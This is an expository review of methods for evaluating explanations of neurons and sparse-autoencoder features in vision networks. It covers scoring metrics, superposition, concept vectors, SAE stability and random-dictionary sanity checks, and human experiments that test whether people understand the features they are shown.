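*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why the choice of score matters. A collection has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires only on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet".

| Proposed name | Share of firing pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that make the unit fire | IoU |
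|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One test shows people the images that activate a unit most strongly and asks whether a name fits them. This measures only the first share. For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" does as well as "pet", because people don't see the bears and other animals that fail to activate it. Another test measures the second share by generating pictures of what the name describes and checking whether they activate the unit. On this test, "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". Ji and colleagues' activation rate is a score of this second type, so a unit that responds to all dogs would pass under the name "pug".

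Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scoring methods themselves in two ways. They took a unit's correct labels and either deleted half at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow, or added as many false labels as there were correct ones, which imitates a name that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scoring methods, only five passed clearly: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two standard measures that penalise both kinds of error, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures came from patterns that are rare in the collection. For these patterns, almost every picture neither fits the name nor activates the unit, so a score that counts those pictures as agreement barely falls when the name is bad.

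So IoU is a reasonable measure, although 0.04 is a low threshold. AUC did not pass, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge, and they added the correlation partly for that reason. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct names they knew, such as those in final layers, to see which score best separated right names from wrong ones. Correlation reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the share of top images that fit the name reached 0.67.

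### Testing names on fresh photographs

A name that fits the images used to choose it may not fit others. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a ResNet trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. The researchers studied a late layer of 64 units. For each unit, they gave a logical-reasoning program the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. The program looked for a description that separated the two sets, drawing on about two million categories from Wikipedia. The researchers then searched Google Images for each description and ran the images they found through the network.

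All the descriptions fitted the original images closely, scoring above 0.96 out of 1, but their results on new images varied widely. "Paper towels, jar" had scored 0.999, but its unit responded to none of the 87 photographs found under that name. For "crosswalk", 89% of crosswalk photographs activated the unit, as did 29% of the others. The researchers confirmed a name if at least 80% of the photographs found under it activated the unit, regardless of how many others did. Twenty first-choice names met this standard.

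The rule ignores false alarms, and these can be severe. One unit had "building, dome" as its second-choice name. It fired on 90.4% of the photographs found under that name, so it missed fewer than one in ten, but it also fired on 78.2% of the other photographs. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs includes 100 domed buildings. At those rates, the result would be roughly:

| | Unit fires | Unit stays silent |
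|---|---|---|
| 100 domed buildings | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| 900 other pictures | 704 false alarms | 196 correct silences |

Only 90 of the 794 photographs that make the unit fire (11%) show a domed building, barely more than the 10% expected from picking photographs at random. The 90.4% figure is accurate, but it is almost no help in judging how far to trust the unit when it fires.

A unit also counts as firing at a lower activation than the 2023 paper states. The paper sets the threshold at 80% of the unit's maximum, but its other figures rule this out. For the crosswalk unit, that threshold is 8.72. If 91% of a set of photographs had reached it, as the paper reports, the set's mean activation would be at least 7.9, but the reported mean is 4.17. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron* (2024) repeats the crosswalk figures without the 80% condition. *Error-margin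 Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the dome unit's 90.4% and 78.2% under "any activation above zero".

In their follow-up, the dome unit's false-alarm rate falls to 45% when the firing threshold is set at 20% of the maximum activation, to 15% at 40%, and to 2.6% at 60%. A higher threshold also misses at least as many domes, and probably more. The study's tables give the hit rate only for activations above zero, so we can't tell from them whether any threshold makes the unit a good dome detector.

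The follow-up also misinterprets these rates. A unit named "buffet" exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and the researchers infer that a detection at that level would be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That is true only if buffets are common. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the unit exceeds that level on all 10, it also does so on about 123 of the other 990, so about 92% of its detections are wrong.

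False-alarm rates also depend on the comparison pictures. When the researchers replaced the Google photographs with scenes from ADE20K, whose annotations they had paid people to complete, the dome unit's false-alarm rate, counting any activation, fell from 78% to 26%, while the buffet unit's rose from 33% to 40%. The misses are uncertain too, because a search engine doesn't always return what the user asked for. One "crosswalk" photograph that didn't activate the crosswalk unit showed mostly sky and a sign.

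### Are there object detectors in the hidden layers?

Gale and colleagues pressed the same point against the whole practice of calling hidden units object detectors. They applied several measures of selectivity to a large set of AlexNet's units:

| Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Does every picture of the category activate the unit more than every other picture does? |
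| Precision | What share of the unit's top-activating images belong to the category? |
| Mean-activation selectivity | How far apart are the average activations inside and outside the category? |
| Network Dissection | How well do the unit's activations outline the object? |
| Human judgement | Do people recognise an object in the unit's synthetic image? |
| Signal detection | How many pictures of the category does the unit catch, and how many others set it off? |

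The measures disagreed about how selective the units were. Precision, like the mean-activation formula, made units look too selective. For example, suppose 95 of a unit's top 100 images show bell peppers, and the collection contains about 1,300 bell-pepper images. Precision is 95%, but a threshold that admits only those 100 images misses 93% of the bell-pepper images. A lower threshold would catch more of them but might also admit many images of other things.

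Gale and colleagues then tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. These units also missed many pictures of their objects and gave many false alarms. The researchers concluded that networks of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

If "detector" has its everyday meaning, as in "smoke detector", they have the stronger argument, because a smoke alarm with the dome unit's record would be too unreliable to use. The finding contradicts Zhou, Bau and colleagues' use of the word, but not Network Dissection's measurements. A unit can have an IoU just above 0.04 and still produce many misses and false alarms.

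The conclusion also concerns only objects. In the same network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), Olah and colleagues found strong evidence of curve detectors. A test can also underrate a unit by using the wrong category. A flawless wheel detector, tested as a car detector, would give false alarms on buses and bicycles.

Another response is to accept that single units will give false alarms. Dalal and colleagues consider it natural for a network to spread information over several units, so they also checked groups of units with related names. One "skyscraper" unit in their network responded to 99% of skyscraper photographs and 55% of other photographs. When they required that unit and three related ones to respond together, the false alarms fell to 13%, but the group responded to only 81% of the skyscraper photographs.

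## What can be done when one unit responds to several things?

Some false alarms may occur because a unit is polysemantic, like the channel whose synthetic images showed cats, foxes and cars. If a researcher names that channel "animal face", every car it responds to counts as a false alarm. A better name won't help, because the channel doesn't detect a single pattern. A direction that combines several units might correspond to a single pattern.

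The main reason to expect such directions is the superposition hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, which can take negative values, and has to represent wheels, fur and windows. With one unit per feature, it would have to leave one out. Instead, it can use three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

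| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Windows | −0.5 | −0.866 |

A picture with only wheels gives the activations (1, 0). To recover a feature's value, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's row and add the results. This gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for wheels and −0.5 for both fur and windows. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. The method works equally well for a picture with only fur or only windows.

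If the picture shows both wheels and fur, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.866). The readout is now 0.5 for wheels, −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 for fur, and −1 for windows. The −1 for windows becomes zero.

```
picture shows     activations      wheels   fur   windows
wheels            (1, 0)           1        0     0
fur               (-0.5, 0.866)    0        1     0
wheels and fur    (0.5, 0.866)     0.5      0.5   0
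all three         (0, 0)           0        0     0
```

When two of the three features appear together, each registers at half strength. When all three appear, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an empty picture. Both units are polysemantic (unit 2, for example, rises for fur and falls for windows), but each of the three directions corresponds to a single feature.

This arrangement works better when features rarely occur together. If three features each appear independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them have more than one, compared with 57% if each feature appears in half of all pictures. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest.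 When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Layers with hundreds of units have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

However, many layers apply a step such as replacing negative values with zero to each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with single units. This would explain why InceptionV1 has such clean curve detectors, and why Network Dissection matched units to concepts better than it matched randomly rotated directions.

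Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. Superposition also isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic units. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result in which random starting weights produce some polysemantic units even when there are more units than features. Training a network to avoid the problem has had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a different activation function is reported to have increased the number of monosemantic units but made others harder to interpret. Most researchers therefore leave the network as it is and look for directions after training.

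### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that a researcher finds from examples. To find one for "striped", the researcher runs striped and unstriped pictures through the network, records the layer's activations, and trains a simple classifier on them. The classifier gives each unit a weight so that the weighted sum is high for striped pictures and low for the others, and these weights define the direction. Suppose a layer has two units whose average activations are (5, 1) on striped pictures and (1, 3) on the rest. The weights (2, −1) give sums of 9 and −1, so they separate the two averages well. Another method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class prediction, such as "zebra", is to changes along that direction.

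The classifier can use any difference between the two sets. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the direction may respond to grass. The classifier can also separate pictures that were grouped at random, because in a layer with 768 channels, a weighted sum can almost always split 769 pictures perfectly into any two groups. A perfect score on the supplied examples therefore means little unless the direction also works on new ones.

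Someone also has to think of the concept first, but Sharma (2026) argues in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* that the cues a network relies on may be local, mixed together or hard to list in advance.

### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and combines only a few of them to approximate each set of activations. It does not need to be given a list of concepts.

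Sharma gives a compact example. The network under study recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last convolutional stage produces a 7-by-7 grid for each picture, with 768 channels at every position, so each picture supplies 49 lists of 768 numbers. For each list x, the SAE's encoder computes 8,192 coefficients, and its decoder uses them to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

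x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is how much of that direction the SAE uses. In the SAE literature, "feature" usually means a direction together with its coefficient. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, an L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the size of each coefficient, which pushes most coefficients to zero.

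The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. For the picture with only wheels, suppose the dictionary contains the correct direction and λ is 0.2. A coefficient of 1 rebuilds the activations perfectly and adds a penalty of 0.2. A coefficient of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.01 and adds a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Because 0.19 is the lower total, training shrinks the coefficient from 1 to 0.9. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

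A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have the right dictionary and still give the wrong coefficients for a picture that contains several features. When wheels and fur appear together, only one pair of features gives the activations (0.5, 0.866), so a search through the possible pairs would recover both at full strength. The encoder instead computes every coefficient in one step, which makes it fast enough for millions of pictures but less accurate.

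Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but some of its features were still polysemantic. While one feature responded to the struts between a biplane's wings, another responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s and sometimes to the area around the engine.

### What dictionary size and sparsity change

The person training an SAE chooses how large the dictionary is and how sparse the coefficients should be. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately and has room for more specific features. Greater sparsity leaves fewer features to examine for each patch but loses more of the original activations.

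Neither setting has an obviously correct value. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so "dog" might become "spaniel", "husky" and "terrier". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this as feature splitting. It is harmless if someone wants to find breeds, but it means the number of features an SAE finds isn't the number the network has.

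Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose a patch showing a husky contains a general dog pattern and a husky pattern, at right angles and each with a strength of 1. With a separate direction for each pattern, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, before multiplying by λ. With a single direction that combines them, the penalty is √2, about 1.41, and the patch is rebuilt equally well. Training therefore favours a "husky" feature that includes the dog pattern, and the "dog" feature does not activate on huskies. The top-activating images for "dog" would all show dogs, so inspecting them would not show that the feature misses huskies.

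In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features in a language model miss texts that should activate them. They gave another language model 15 short texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the failures were usually due to the features rather than to the new texts.

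Only 82 of the 1,347 interpretable features (6%) failed. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, either because they were rare or because they didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, as we would expect from absorption.

Features in vision models also miss cases, and these misses are easy to see. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show features whose activation maps have holes inside the object they should cover, while other features respond in those holes. They attribute this to the training loss, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches along with their coefficients would not change the loss, so training does not favor a feature that covers a whole staircase over one that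 covers scattered pieces.

Their alternative splits each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, which should resemble that of neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data with a known dictionary, it recovered the true concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, it produced features shaped more like whole regions but lost some fine spatial detail.

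### Do two training runs find the same features?

An SAE starts from random weights. If a feature belongs to the network under study, a second SAE with a different random start should find it too.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained each kind of SAE four times on activations from vision models. They paired the directions from different runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions, they found:

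| Method | Variation reproduced | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF, an older method | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

They interpret an average near 0.5 as meaning that roughly half the concepts survive a new run and half are replaced. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had shifted by 60 degrees and no concept had survived intact.

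The archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of typical activations, and the relaxed version allows small departures from those averages. It appears to be as stable as the older method, without its poor reconstruction.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the stability. All the archetypal runs start from the same dictionary, so they agree perfectly before training begins. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on a language model, the dictionaries ended up about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, where 0 means identical. They also found that the typical activations used for DINOv2 all point partly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.30 that falls to zero after subtracting their mean. This shared direction can make dictionaries look more alike than they are.

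I find the criticism of the stability claim convincing, but it doesn't dispose of the archetypal SAE's other results.

Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each and checked whether some feature tracked each object's presence. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were right 95% of the time and TopK SAEs 81%. TopK SAEs did little better than always answering "absent", which would be right 80% of the time because there were 20 possible objects.

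Defenders of SAEs reply that ordinary ones can be consistent when trained well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an agreement of 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on a language model, and closely matched directions tended to receive similar descriptions. They also show that, under certain conditions, two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary except for the order and scale of its entries. Real SAEs don't fully meet these conditions, which include perfect reconstruction and suitable training data.

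Studies disagree on whether TopK is more consistent than the L1 penalty. Song and colleagues found it more consistent in language models, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent in language models, as did Fel and colleagues on DINOv2. Differences in what counts as an independent run and in which features each study includes may explain some of the disagreement.

Similar directions can still respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared how a vision model's output changed after removing a feature with how it changed after removing that feature's closest match from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. SigLIP, in the second row, is a vision model trained on pictures with text.

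| Model, layer and dictionary size | Average active features per patch | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The SAE with the most active features had the worst result. It used 552 features to describe a patch that has only 768 numbers, which is hardly sparse. But the layers, models and dictionary sizes also differ, so the table can't show that using so many features caused the poor result. Li trained these SAEs on 4,000 pictures, while Fel and colleagues used 1.28 million, and more data might improve agreement. For now, anyone who names a feature in a vision model should check that it reappears in another run.

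### Would a random dictionary do as well?

Researchers often defend an SAE by pointing out that it reconstructs its input well and that its features are easy to describe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE could meet both criteria without learning the right directions.

The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

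For real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, they trained SAEs on language models with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. These are the results for one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model:

| What training could change | Variation reproduced | Picking out a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary directions only slightly | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
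| Everything except the dictionary directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Picking out a concept" measures how well the single best feature identifies something such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. "Editing a fact" measures whether changing the features can, for example, make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the people there.

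They also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and those whose directions could change only slightly scored 0.88. Guessing would again score 0.5.

These near-matches are a serious problem for the scores, but the second SAE in the table learned more than the label "random" suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows them to turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction turned that far can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Completely frozen directions did much worse at reconstruction and editing.

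The encoder could also learn when each feature should respond, which is what the description test measures. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A high description score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the right directions, though it may show that the encoder has learned a recognisable pattern.

There is much less evidence from vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and completely random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the pictures that activated their features. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. They gave no scores for this comparison. They describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

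The closest test on vision models that reports numbers is one of Li's controls. Li matched trained features to features from SAEs with frozen random directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the removal test. This shows that the 12–70% pass rates for trained SAEs didn't arise by chance. It doesn't answer Korznikov and colleagues, however, because features from a random dictionary could all fail Li's test and still receive convincing names. A random direction in 768 dimensions is very unlikely to lie close enough to a trained one to pass.

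## Do people understand the features they are shown?

A feature can receive a convincing name even when its direction is partly random, so a convincing name is weak evidence that anyone understands the feature. Asking people whether they find a feature interpretable isn't much better. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students looked at pictures of each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. No answer could be wrong, so this measured only whether the students thought they understood the feature. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) had 32 people choose the best of four options for each feature: the paper's label, CLIP-Dissect's label, a random label or "none of the above". They preferred the paper's labels to CLIP-Dissect's, but they saw only the five images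 that activated each feature most, so they could still have chosen a label that was too broad.

A stricter test is to have people use what they have seen to predict something they haven't.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that later experiments adapted. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and the participant picks the one that activates the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

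With photographs as references, participants were right 92% of the time. With synthetic images made by the 2017 method, they were right 82% of the time and took about 3.7 seconds longer. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them. The gap was wider in a second experiment, with 91% accuracy for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. People who knew about CNNs did no better than people who didn't, and channels hand-picked for their clarity were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

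Photographs may have an advantage over synthetic images because the question people are asked is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest another reason for the advantage. They found that synthetic images activate different units from photographs through most of the network.

Synthetic images are supposed to be better at isolating the cause of a response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs that strongly activated a unit. The researchers made two copies of each photograph and covered a different part of each copy with a plain square. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants saw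 reference images and had to say which copy activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic references and 66–67% with photographs or other references.

With no references at all, they were right 60% of the time. Covering the main object is a reasonable guess at what hurts the activation, whatever the unit responds to. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference it makes:

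P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By this measure, synthetic images were worth about 7 percentage points in the covering task, and photographs were worth no more.

### Nine models and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the two-photograph task to 767 units in nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on one million to 400 million images. Larger models were no easier to understand, even though they have more units and less need for superposition. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, which was then almost a decade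 old.

Even that 80% overstates how well people understand the units, because the two photographs they chose between came from the extremes of the unit's activations. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does, so people seem to understand only a very small part of what a unit does.

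*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. It measures how similar each of the two photographs looks to each set of references, then estimates how likely that comparison is to give the right answer. The program's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human scores would allow. The program also predicted which new units would be easy or hard for 236 participants.

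The program made it possible to score 835 models, and the better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. But the program only measures visual similarity and does not identify what a unit detects. If visual similarity alone predicts people's scores this well, people may also be matching pictures rather than working out the feature.

### Right answers without understanding

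In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) identified another shortcut. If the weakly activating references show monkeys and so does one of the two photographs, a participant can reject that photograph and get the right answer without knowing what the feature is.

Colin and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by choosing weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. They then compared single units with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, an alternative to SAEs. In ResNet-50, people were right 76.2% of the time for units and 85.1% for directions. In VGG16, an older network, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also favours directions over units in AlexNet. In an exploratory test, however, the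 automated program found no systematic difference between SAE directions and units. The human evidence is more direct, although Colin and colleagues judged, after inspecting their trials, that they had only partly blocked the shortcut.

Four of the same researchers later measured how much such shortcuts raise scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs carry little or no information about the feature, so people should have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

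The earlier study had put ResNet-50 ahead, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |

Subtraction isn't the only possible correction, though. Suppose people understand a share k of the trials and rely on shortcuts for the rest, where they are right at the baseline rate b. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)b, which gives

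k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

k is 23.0 / 40.0 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 / 46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, so by this calculation the two are practically tied. The control shows convincingly that the original scores can't be compared across models, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

### Where does the feature fire, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the choice between two photographs. They studied features from SAEs trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled pictures. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, trained for general use. To find features that mattered for classification, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and, for each photograph, chose the three features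 that contributed most to each model's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature fired. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire, or described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

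The click score, called localizability, depends on how hot the heatmap is where the person clicks. A click at the map's average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. Suppose 70% of the pixels are cooler than average. A click on a pixel hotter than 94% of the map is four-fifths of the way from 70% to 100%, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A click on a pixel hotter than 35% of the map is halfway from 0% to 70%, so it scores 0.25.

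The descriptions received two scores. For plausibility, CLIP compared each description with crops of the places where the feature fired most strongly. Descriptions of unrelated features would score about 0.19. For agreement, a language program measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. These are the results, with localizability multiplied by 100:

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
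|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of about the same size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility scale is short, so the differences are larger than they look. ViT-B scores 0.083 above 0.19, while DINOv2 scores 0.069 above it, about a sixth less.

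The result doesn't seem to depend on which features the SAEs happened to find. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and kept only the 50% to 84% of features that reappeared in it. No model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the others.

The heatmaps are a weaker point because they are attribution maps, which only estimate the "correct" place to click. The researchers made them with a method called RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the activation changes. When they scored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B's score fell to 73.8, DINOv3's to 72.4 and DINOv2's to 64.9. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order of the models stays the same. The gap between ViT-B and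 DINOv2 supports this, but the evidence that supervised models beat DINOv3 and CLIP at this task is much weaker.

The click task also lacks the control that made the criticism of the older task so effective, a group that sees no explanation. People might click on the main object whatever the feature is, and without that group we can't tell how much of ViT-B's score of 86 comes from this. The instructions warned participants that the feature need not concern the main object, but the researchers had selected features that mattered for classification, and many of these probably do respond to it.

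A different weakness of CLIP's scores is that they measure whether a description suits the pictures, not whether it names what the network responded to in them. "Dog's snout" would suit a set of snouts even if the feature responded to wet, shiny surfaces. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly measure correctness, but they did check that the result wasn't peculiar to CLIP by repeating the scoring with six other vision-language models. ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP's features came last even when a SigLIP model did the scoring. Agreement between people doesn't depend on a model's scores, but people can also agree on the wrong name.

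To explain why more capable models have features that are harder to understand, Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to a person. A simpler possibility is that the test suits the supervised models. It uses everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the supervised models learned to predict labels that people gave to pictures. Features that follow those labels should be easy to point to and describe. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

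The participants were members of the public, recruited online. Borowski and colleagues found that experts in neural networks do no better, but the images were everyday photographs, which people can recognise without special knowledge. A specialist in satellite images might recognise a pattern of crops or irrigation that most people could not name, so these scores may not apply to land-cover models.

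### Confidence is a poor guide

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Average confidence also ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across the models, so it would be a poor way to rank them even if it were more accurate.

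In the 2023 experiment, confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right. People's confident answers were more often right for almost all nine models when the references were photographs, but for at most two when the references were synthetic. Participants in that experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right, while someone labelling features alone usually gets no such feedback.

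### What predicted understanding

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the six models that went with higher scores. These are some of the correlations they found:

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling every pixel | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping patches into objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
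| Using the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Matching people's fine-grained similarity judgements | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Matching people's broad similarity judgements | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality of the features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

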